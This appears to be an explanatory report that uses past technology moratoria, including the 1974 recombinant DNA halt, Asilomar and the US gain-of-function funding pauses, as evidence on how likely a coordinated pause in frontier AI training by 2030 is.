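# Past technology moratoria as evidence on the chance of a coordinated AI pause

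## What is a technology moratorium, and how can past ones tell us anything about AI?

A technology moratorium is a declared suspension of work on a technology until a set date or until certain conditions are met. Scientists and governments have adopted several since the mid-twentieth century. In 1974 biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Nuclear powers have suspended their test explosions, and scientists have mostly refrained from editing human embryos that would grow into children. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Since then, researchers and, more recently, some heads of AI companies have proposed halting AI development.

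Most of the AI industry has never paused at once, so there are no cases from which to estimate how likely such a pause is. Past moratoria on other technologies are the closest evidence available.

### What counts as a moratorium

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a "temporary or provisional prohibition" of a specified activity. The two UCLA legal scholars wanted to know whether a moratorium would help with climate engineering, meaning deliberate large-scale changes to the climate. They found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two cases, so they collected twelve. They place a moratorium between consent and prohibition, because once it ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under new controls, or become permanently illegal. Anyone designing a moratorium must decide which activity it covers, who adopts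 it, who must obey it, and what ends it. It can end on a set date, after an outside event, or through a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting.

A ban, unlike a moratorium, has no built-in end, though campaigners sometimes blur the two. Ordinary regulation lets an activity continue under rules. The line between regulation and a moratorium can also be hard to draw, as the European Union's treatment of genetically modified crops shows. In 1999 twelve member states, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend further authorizations until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, traceability and labeling. The first approval under the new rules came in April 2004. Most observers considered the intervening years a moratorium. The EU's official position, Herzog and Parson note, is that there never was one and that it was only being prudent and taking its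 time. A stop like this, which holds in practice although no rule formally declares it, is a de facto moratorium.

Conditional rules also resemble moratoria. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes "if-then commitments," in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model ever gains a certain dangerous capability, such as the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must delay the model. The promise delays nothing until a model gains the capability, and it becomes a halt only if the developer then has to stop and wait for the safeguards.

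People gave up some technologies for reasons other than fear. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut off a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. This ended one agency's spending but didn't prohibit anyone else from trying. The example comes from a long list of delayed and abandoned technologies that the researcher Matthijs Maas compiled for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas admits that motives are hard to separate. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were abandoned because of both cost and worry about risk. But he thinks people are usually too pessimistic about restraint, because they remember the weapons that states built and overlook the ones they didn't. When someone does bring up an unbuilt weapon, the usual response is that it would never have worked anyway.

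He may well be right about that, but listing every abandoned project would make restraint look more common than it is. Below, "halt" therefore means only a deliberate stop: a moratorium, a de facto moratorium, or a funding pause that a government imposes out of caution.

### Three types of moratorium

The twelve cases run from Antarctic land claims to human cloning, and Herzog and Parson sort them by purpose.

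A risk-management moratorium gives researchers time to study a danger. Its supporters believe that an activity could do serious harm, that nobody understands or controls the harm well enough, and that continuing makes things worse, usually because the activity is growing fast. The stop has to be collective, because a laboratory that stops alone achieves little while others continue, and it has to allow the research that would measure the danger. Ideally, it ends when researchers have assessed the risk and somebody has put controls in place. The recombinant DNA and virus moratoria were both of this kind. Scientists doing the risky work supported both, though they may also have had motives other than concern for the public, since a voluntary stop can calm outsiders and let insiders keep writing the rules.

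Principled-conflict moratoria arise where opponents think an activity is wrong in itself and accept a moratorium because they can't get a ban. Herzog and Parson expect that insiders will never back one, so a government or other outside authority has to impose it. Evidence about safety does little to end it. Under the whaling moratorium, a scientific committee repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without wiping them out, and opponents responded by attacking the committee's methods. Such a moratorium ends when the politics or the science changes. Opponents of dumping radioactive waste at sea eventually built enough support to turn a moratorium into a full prohibition. In fetal research, the only pure example of this type among the twelve, the dispute eased as scientists developed sources of stem cells other than embryos.

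The third type, the bargaining moratorium, protects a negotiation. The parties know their own interests fairly well and expect to gain from a deal, but each is tempted to do something that could wreck the talks, such as testing another bomb while diplomats prepare a test ban. They therefore agree not to take such actions. In Antarctica, countries had an incentive to build new bases to strengthen their territorial claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 removed that incentive by providing that no new activity could support a claim, while leaving existing claims as they stood. A bargaining moratorium ends when the parties reach the agreement they wanted, but it may also continue without one. The freeze on Antarctic claims had lasted more than fifty years when Herzog and Parson wrote, and the original dispute had lost much of its force.

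Seven of the twelve cases fit only one type. The other five were adopted for mixed reasons, which makes them harder to end, because a risk assessment can satisfy only people whose objection was about risk. Most proposals for AI resemble the first type, in which work stops until researchers understand something better. A halt among rival states would probably also have to work as a bargaining moratorium, since each state would be tempted to push ahead during the talks.

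### What a coordinated AI pause would be

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate about pausing AI in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. Sorting pauses by who is supposed to stop clears up much of the confusion and gives four levels.

A company can pause on its own. In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safeguards first. No incident forced the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Those narrow leads are also the problem with a unilateral pause, in which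 one developer or state stops while its rivals continue. The longer it lasts, the more of its lead the pausing party loses.

Several companies can stop together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay for the company that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that he believed broader measures were necessary. He has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a definite milestone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect, as reported in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Anthropic has asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown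 in case models begin building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had described a more mechanical scheme three years earlier, in an interview for Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*. Developers would run specific tests for dangerous capabilities, and when one developer's model failed, all of them would pause. The pauses would have no fixed length, and there could be many of them. An outside auditor could write the duty to pause into its contracts with each developer. Schuett did not much like the purely voluntary version and thought governments should enforce the rule at some point.

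A single state can order the developers on its territory to stop. Amodei has asked for legislation that would give regulators a narrower version of this power, letting them block the training of models whose risks they judge unacceptable. The state could find violators by tracking the specialized chips that large training runs need. Its order would not apply to developers abroad.

Several states can stop jointly, by treaty or otherwise. The participants in the 2023 debate had roughly this in mind when they described a pause that might succeed. Governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as the amount OpenAI used for GPT-4, and would refuse to export advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The most ambitious proposal of this sort is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,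 a nonprofit whose researchers think the present course will probably lead to human extinction. Barnett and Scher propose a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which they think could take decades.

A coordinated AI pause is a deliberate stop or cap on training the most capable AI models that binds most leading developers at the same time. One company acting alone cannot bring that about, but action at any of the other three levels could. At the third level, the United States alone would be enough, because most of the leading developers are there.

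This is still too loose to assign a probability to. The probability of "an AI pause" is 1 if a six-week delay at one company counts, because that has already happened, and may be close to zero if only a worldwide moratorium lasting decades counts. An estimate has to specify the level, the activity, the minimum length and the deadline. The rest of this report uses the following version.

- **Level:** more than half of the frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day) stop at the same time, under a public agreement, a law or a treaty.
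- **Activity:** they stop training models more capable than the best existing ones, or keep all training below a common cap. They may go on using existing models and doing safety research.
- **Minimum length:** six months.
- **Deadline:** the pause begins by December 31, 2030.

A cap counts only if it prevents training that developers would otherwise have done. A common limit set far above anything the companies plan to build would not prevent any. Similarly, one objection to the 2023 letter was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway, so they could have "paused" without changing their plans.

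Six months and 2030 are partly arbitrary. The letter's signatories asked for six months, which at the present pace is long enough for a company to lose its lead. The 2030 deadline is about four years away, and a forecast over that period might still be useful. A longer minimum, an earlier deadline or a requirement that Chinese developers take part can only lower the probability, since every pause that meets the stricter test also meets the looser one.

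The probability of a coordinated pause matters to people choosing what safety research to do. Research that needs fifteen years to produce results is worth little if far more capable systems arrive in five. A likely pause would make it much more valuable by giving it more time. Six months would be too short to help such a project, but a pause that ends when conditions are met, instead of on a set date, could last much longer than its minimum.

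### Reference classes and base rates

To estimate a probability from past cases, forecasters choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases they compare with the new one. They then calculate the base rate, which is how often the outcome in question occurred in that set.

Suppose a woman has given up alcohol for January, and a colleague wonders whether she will last the month. In past years, twenty people in their office started a dry January and twelve finished, so the base rate is 60%. Five of the twenty had stopped on a doctor's advice, and four of those five finished. If she is also following a doctor's advice, 80% may be the better figure, though it is based on only five people. Now suppose it is still December and she has only said she might start. Another thirty people said the same in past years and never began. The right reference class then includes all fifty people, twelve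 of whom finished, so the base rate drops to 24%.

People have called for a coordinated pause on AI, but nobody has begun one. Herzog and Parson studied only enacted moratoria, whether formal or de facto. They left out mere proposals, such as a 2015 call for a moratorium on editing the human germ line (the genes that pass to descendants). Their twelve cases are good evidence on what moratoria are for and how they end, but they can't show how often a call for a moratorium succeeds, because that requires also counting the calls that didn't lead to one.

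The choice of reference class can matter just as much. Maas reports in his essay for Verfassungsblog that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. A forecaster who compares AI with those programs will start from a high rate of restraint, though the comparison may not be fair. Maas wants forecasters to consider this "outside view" of the historical record alongside an "inside view" of the particular technology. Past technologies were easier to give up when they took a long time to develop with no profitable use along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. In 2022, he found these features weak or missing in AI.

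## Why did biologists stop recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and why did they start again?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA and to copy it inside bacteria. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy as they multiply. A researcher can cut open a plasmid with an enzyme, join a foreign gene to the cut ends and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene too. Cloning a gene in this way gave biologists enough copies of it to study, and suggested that bacteria might one day make human proteins such as insulin.

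The experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that altered bacteria could escape the laboratory, settle in people and spread genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance. In 1974 nobody had the data to estimate how likely that was.

### Berg's laboratory stops alone

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors, into the bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Robert Pollack was teaching. In June, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, Pollack phoned Berg and urged him not to go ahead. If SV40 turned out to cause cancer in people, bacteria carrying its genes might spread the disease.

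*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz was more worried, partly because she feared where genetic engineering might lead, and told him she was dropping the project. That October David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube. Berg then suspended the work, and nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid into a living cell. Mertz later made the same kind of hybrid by a much simpler method that she had helped to discover. When someone at a 1972 meeting asked whether she had tried the hybrid in bacteria, she answered that she had sterilized it instead.

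Berg's halt was unilateral, and his rivals soon overtook him. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the simpler method on plasmids that carried genes for antibiotic resistance. By March 1973 they had cloned recombinant DNA in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them without telling Berg, and by October the three had cloned DNA from a frog. Yi thinks Berg's suspension gave Cohen and Boyer the chance to get ahead. Mertz had made a hybrid that might have made her the first person to clone a gene.

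Some scientists thought even the caution Berg proposed was excessive. In January 1973, Berg organized a conference on the hazards of tumor viruses at Asilomar, in California. Francis Black of Yale argued there that safety measures would delay a cure for cancer, and that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives saved. Berg later tested his own staff for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

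### The 1974 letter

In June 1973 Boyer announced his and Cohen's results at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Several participants were alarmed at how easy the technique was. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for an expert panel, and the Academy asked Berg to lead it.

By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Some wanted to do the tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Berg said he was "really shocked." His own restraint had not deterred them, and at a meeting at MIT in April 1974 his committee agreed to ask the whole field to wait.

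The appeal appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974, and also in *Nature* and a third leading journal. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that those bacteria did not already have, or that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature
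- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA

The signers asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not to put off, experiments that cloned ordinary animal genes, as Morrow had done with the frog DNA. They urged care because animal cells might contain DNA resembling that of tumor viruses. This left open the work that pointed toward insulin-making bacteria, though some laboratories may have stopped more than the signers asked.

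The signers admitted that they were acting on potential risk and had few data. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The halt was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Accepting either condition mattered because the second was much easier to meet.

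James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had suggested the meeting partly to keep the delay short, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history of science magazine *Distillations*. He signed the letter but soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so.

### Who kept to the halt?

The moratorium was "universally observed," according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Herzog and Parson agree that every researcher complied, including those who thought the danger exaggerated. But their evidence is Berg's own recollections, and he was not a neutral witness. The signers arranged no inspections and no register of experiments, so a laboratory could have broken the moratorium without being detected.

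There are still reasons to think compliance was high. The signers included the people whose work the halt would hurt most, such as David Baltimore of MIT, who set aside his own polio studies. The field was also small and depended on a few suppliers. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the cutting enzyme, and other groups were writing to Stanford for plasmids. Gossip also helped expose violations. When a UCSF laboratory broke the later NIH rules in 1977, a rumor soon reached a reporter.

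European scientists had heard about the appeal before it was published. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how members of Berg's committee previewed it at meetings in Belgium and at Cold Spring Harbor in May and June 1974. Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, who both hoped to use the technique, then wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization with ten colleagues from Western Europe and Israel. They asked the organization to consider safety rules and provide special laboratories for risky work.

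The claim that all scientists complied can only cover those who worked in the open. The Russian government admitted after the Soviet collapse that the Soviet Union had kept a secret biological weapons program through these years, despite the 1972 treaty against such weapons. This doesn't prove that Soviet laboratories performed the deferred experiments during the moratorium. But an appeal in scientific journals gave no one a way to find out, and Baltimore kept military uses off the agenda at Asilomar the following year.

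The halt did not stop preparations for commercial use either. Cohen described the cloning method to Stanford's licensing office as a patentable invention on June 24, 1974, a month before the moratorium letter that he and Boyer signed. Stanford filed for the patent in November, during the moratorium. A Stanford administrator worried how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow." The university's lawyers replied that neither man would profit personally. Most scientists at Asilomar did not know about the patent application.

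### Asilomar and the end of the moratorium

About 150 scientists from 16 countries returned to Asilomar in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They soon struggled to agree, because they could not measure the risks and Watson wanted to lift the moratorium with or without agreed guidelines. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident. Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience." The organizers wrote through the night and presented a proposal in the morning. Nearly everyone accepted it, although a minority strongly opposed resuming the work.

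The conference did not establish how dangerous the experiments were. In the official account, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. They proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk, starting out strict and adjusting as knowledge improved. Their four levels of containment ranged from little more than lab coats and a ban on eating and smoking, for work of minimal risk, to air locks, showers and treated exhaust air for work of the highest risk.

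They also proposed a second barrier, using bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The statement's drafters thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Most of the work could start again after only seven months because scientists could make a hybrid unlikely to escape even if they didn't know whether it was dangerous.

Some experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria able to make harmful products.

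The NIH committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules the next day and issued fuller guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH decided against binding regulations because it wanted to be able to change the rules quickly and feared that support for the voluntary guidelines would erode. It could still withhold grants from laboratories that disobeyed, and it paid for most of the research. Herzog and Parson report that most private biotechnology firms also followed the guidelines, to look prudent and avoid stricter laws.

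The NIH began revising the rules within months, as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than feared. By early 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Biologists had also learned that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria can't process, so bacteria were less likely to express such genes by accident. The NIH loosened its restrictions late that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Scientists have since done millions of experiments without a hazardous incident, according to Herzog and Parson. The moratorium gave biologists time to agree on precautions, but almost all the evidence about the danger itself came from work done after it ended.

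### The Cambridge moratorium

Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a separate halt in 1976, after the scientists had ended theirs. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory there for genetic research. Mayor Al Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with the university, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Two weeks after a crowded public hearing, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

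The board visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT and heard more than 100 hours of testimony over several months. It recommended letting the work proceed under rules much like the NIH's, and Cambridge became the first American city to write such rules into law. Distillations describes the Cambridge ordinance in some detail, although the National Library of Medicine says no local controls ever became law.

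Berg had dreaded decisions of this kind, and he traveled the country arguing against what he called "pre-emptive strikes" by local governments. Yet the Cambridge residents, who had no careers at stake, reached conclusions close to the scientists' own. The Cambridge moratorium differed from the 1974 one mainly because a local government imposed it on researchers who had not asked for it. It applied only within the city.

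### What did Asilomar achieve?

Many scientists see Asilomar as proof that researchers can restrain themselves. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, called it the beginning of "an exceptional era for science" and for public discussion of science policy. Baltimore thinks things would have been "a lot worse" without it. Scientists made a real sacrifice by postponing experiments they wanted to do, in a fast-moving field, because of possible harms that nobody had observed.

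Critics consider it a much smaller achievement. The scientists proposed the halt, chose who would debate it and decided when it was over. At the opening session, Baltimore excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from the discussion. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but never did. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers who did attend, told the scientists that weighing the benefits against the risks was a decision for society, not for them.

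Herzog and Parson think the scientists wanted to keep outsiders from writing the rules but were also genuinely cautious. Avoiding regulation can't be the whole explanation, since the letter drew attention to a danger that most politicians had never heard of. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national licensing commission with a majority of nonscientists. Scientists lobbied hard against it, Kennedy withdrew his support, and none of the federal bills became law. If the scientists' aim was to keep outsiders away, they nearly achieved the opposite. By 1977 Watson was calling the affair a "tactical mistake."

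The critics are more convincing when they say that the halt was easy to keep. It covered only two types of experiment, a review was expected within months, and no product was on sale. The rules that followed were a harder test, because by then several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned rat insulin DNA with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. But according to Yi, the group discovered the violation on February 4 and kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

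Boyer found a legal way around the NIH rules. Cloning the natural insulin gene would have required a P4 laboratory, but the rules did not cover synthetic DNA, so Genentech, the company he had co-founded in 1976, built the gene from chemicals. Its scientists and their collaborators had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978.

Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in the law school's *On Asilomars* that there had been too few cases to judge whether the Asilomar process works. The 1974 moratorium does show that scientists in a field can voluntarily stop experiments within months of a warning, even without an accident. It is much weaker evidence that they would hold off for years if competitors could make money from the work.

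## Why was gain-of-function research halted, and what followed?

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe to give it a new ability or strengthen an existing one. Most of this work is routine, but a small group of experiments is controversial because it could make a dangerous virus spread more easily, infect new species or cause worse disease. Virologists do these experiments to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could use the published details to make a weapon.

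Researchers halted some gain-of-function work themselves in 2012. The US government stopped funding it in 2014, later resumed, and suspended funding again in 2025 for a much wider range of microbes.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that people usually catch from poultry. Between 2003 and early 2013 there were about 600 known human cases, and up to 60% of the laboratory-confirmed patients died, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security*. The true death rate may be lower, because mild cases are easier to miss. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and researchers wanted to know how easily that could change. They had openly discussed building an H5N1 virus that could spread between people since at least 2004, the biologist Roger Brent told a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian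 Influenza* (2013).

In 2011 two laboratories used H5N1 to make viruses that spread among ferrets. Flu viruses that spread easily among ferrets often spread easily among people too. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that September that his team had mutated H5N1 until it passed between ferrets. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, all of the mutations already existed in wild strains, though no single strain had the full set. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, built a hybrid that also spread among ferrets. According to Müller (2012), *A Plea for Caution*, it combined the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic with H5N1's gene for hemagglutinin, the protein that flu viruses use to attach to cells. The US government partly funded both projects.

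Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both and in December 2011 recommended publishing them without the details of the methods, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. The board's members worried that terrorists could use the details. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them to a journal.

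### The researchers' moratorium of 2012

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on any work that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the live viruses already known to spread among ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* gives these terms. The signers came from China, Japan, North America and Europe. Like Paul Berg's committee in 1974, they arranged no inspections.

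Paul Keim, who chaired the biosecurity board, promoted the idea of a pause together with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and they modeled it in part on the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called such suspensions "almost unheard of" in biomedical research, and the recombinant DNA moratorium was the only earlier one in the United States.

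Berg and his colleagues had stopped because they did not know whether their experiments were dangerous. Fouchier and Kawaoka thought the fears about their own work were overblown, but stopped because the public argument had become intense and they wanted time to win it, or at least settle it.

The moratorium also did little about the danger that had alarmed the biosecurity board, because it suspended experiments and the board was worried about publication. In March the board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts, and by June both journals had published the papers in full. The methods for making the viruses were then public, while the researchers' voluntary moratorium on experiments was still in force.

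Sixty days was too short for governments to review their safety rules, so the researchers extended the halt. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others." In January 2013 the original signers and one new one declared the moratorium over. Their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, used almost the same words, so by their own account little had changed since October. They added that because a transmissible H5N1 virus might arise in nature anyway, the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks.

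Governments had not agreed on what counted as safe. Dutch advisers thought the conditions in Fouchier's original permit were still adequate. The permit required enhanced biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. In the United States, the NIH committee that had grown out of the 1974 letter rejected level 4 because so few laboratories had it. It instead recommended level 3 with extra precautions: staff would work in pairs, store blood samples for later testing, have access to a licensed H5N1 vaccine, and avoid susceptible birds for five days after handling the viruses.

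American-funded work did not resume when the moratorium ended, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was still deciding how to judge such projects. HHS soon set new conditions on funding. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, reported that scientists seeking US money to work with H5N1 or 14 other dangerous agents faced new requirements, while researchers elsewhere were already back at work.

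### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Several accidents at US government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. In June, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned that they might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. In July, a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. Soon afterwards, the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1.

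Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. But they happened in laboratories that were supposed to be among the best-run in the country, and defenders of the ferret work had argued that well-run laboratories could contain such viruses.

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped funding new gain-of-function projects on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS (Reason, 2025). The pause covered experiments likely to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or spread more easily between them through the air. The White House could only ask scientists with existing grants or private funding to stop as well.

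The pause held up about twenty projects, though counts differ slightly, and the NIH later exempted somewhat under half of them. The wording of the pause had covered work that hardly anybody wanted to stop. Some of the exempted projects, for example, aimed to adapt the MERS virus to make laboratory mice sick, since ordinary mice don't catch it. Scientists needed such mice to test treatments for the disease, which was then killing people in the Middle East.

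The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of the research. The biosecurity board used its report to conclude in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function work needed extra review. In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) objects that nobody did such an analysis before the ferret experiments, and that the eventual report dealt mainly with biological risks and never weighed them against the benefits. He has a point about the weighing, because Gryphon's analysts put numbers on many of the risks but described the benefits in words, which left readers to compare the two themselves.

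The White House published guidance in January 2017, and in December HHS turned it into a review framework and ended the pause, a little over three years after it began. The framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause severe illness or death. Before funding a project that would probably create or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen, an agency had to send the proposal to an HHS panel. The panel considered whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether the expected benefits justified the risks.

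Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. Only a handful of projects reached the panel, which in 2018 approved further flu work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

### The 2025 order and its aftermath

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument over gain-of-function research. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, and the United States had funded experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to it. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced rules that would send more studies to special review, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

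Those rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to suspend projects that might qualify. The White House had 120 days to write a new policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control of this research, cautiously supported the order, while other scientists told reporters that its wording was vague enough to cover harmless work, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

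The White House missed its deadline by more than ten months. Meanwhile, 40 projects remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new rules. Tuberculosis is an unlikely cause of a pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies.

The policy that finally appeared, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. It forbids federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that has a substantial risk of doing any of seven things:

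- making a microbe or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or transmissible
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct microbe

Most of this list is about twenty years old. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that a National Academies committee drew up a similar one in 2004. Experiments on the list needed careful review then, but now they can become ineligible for federal funding. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he approves.

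Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funds if a new independent review body concludes that it won't lead to any of them. Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

Much of the policy's effect depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences." Lipsitch said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

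The suspension continued after the policy appeared, and it lasts until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days to write the guidance in one part and 180 in another. The NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), used the shorter period, which put the deadline in mid-November. In late November 2026, more than eighteen months after the order, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the projects as paused. It included other NIH notices from that month but no guidance on gain-of-function work.

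The policy is still a moratorium for projects awaiting review, but it has become a ban on federal funding for research that meets the full definition. The White House must review the policy at least every four years.

### Private money and other countries

Ending government funding for research does not make it illegal. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. Until Congress passes one, a company that takes no federal money can carry on. The policy only "strongly" encourages such a company to adopt similar safeguards and warns that ignoring them may hurt its chances of federal funding later.

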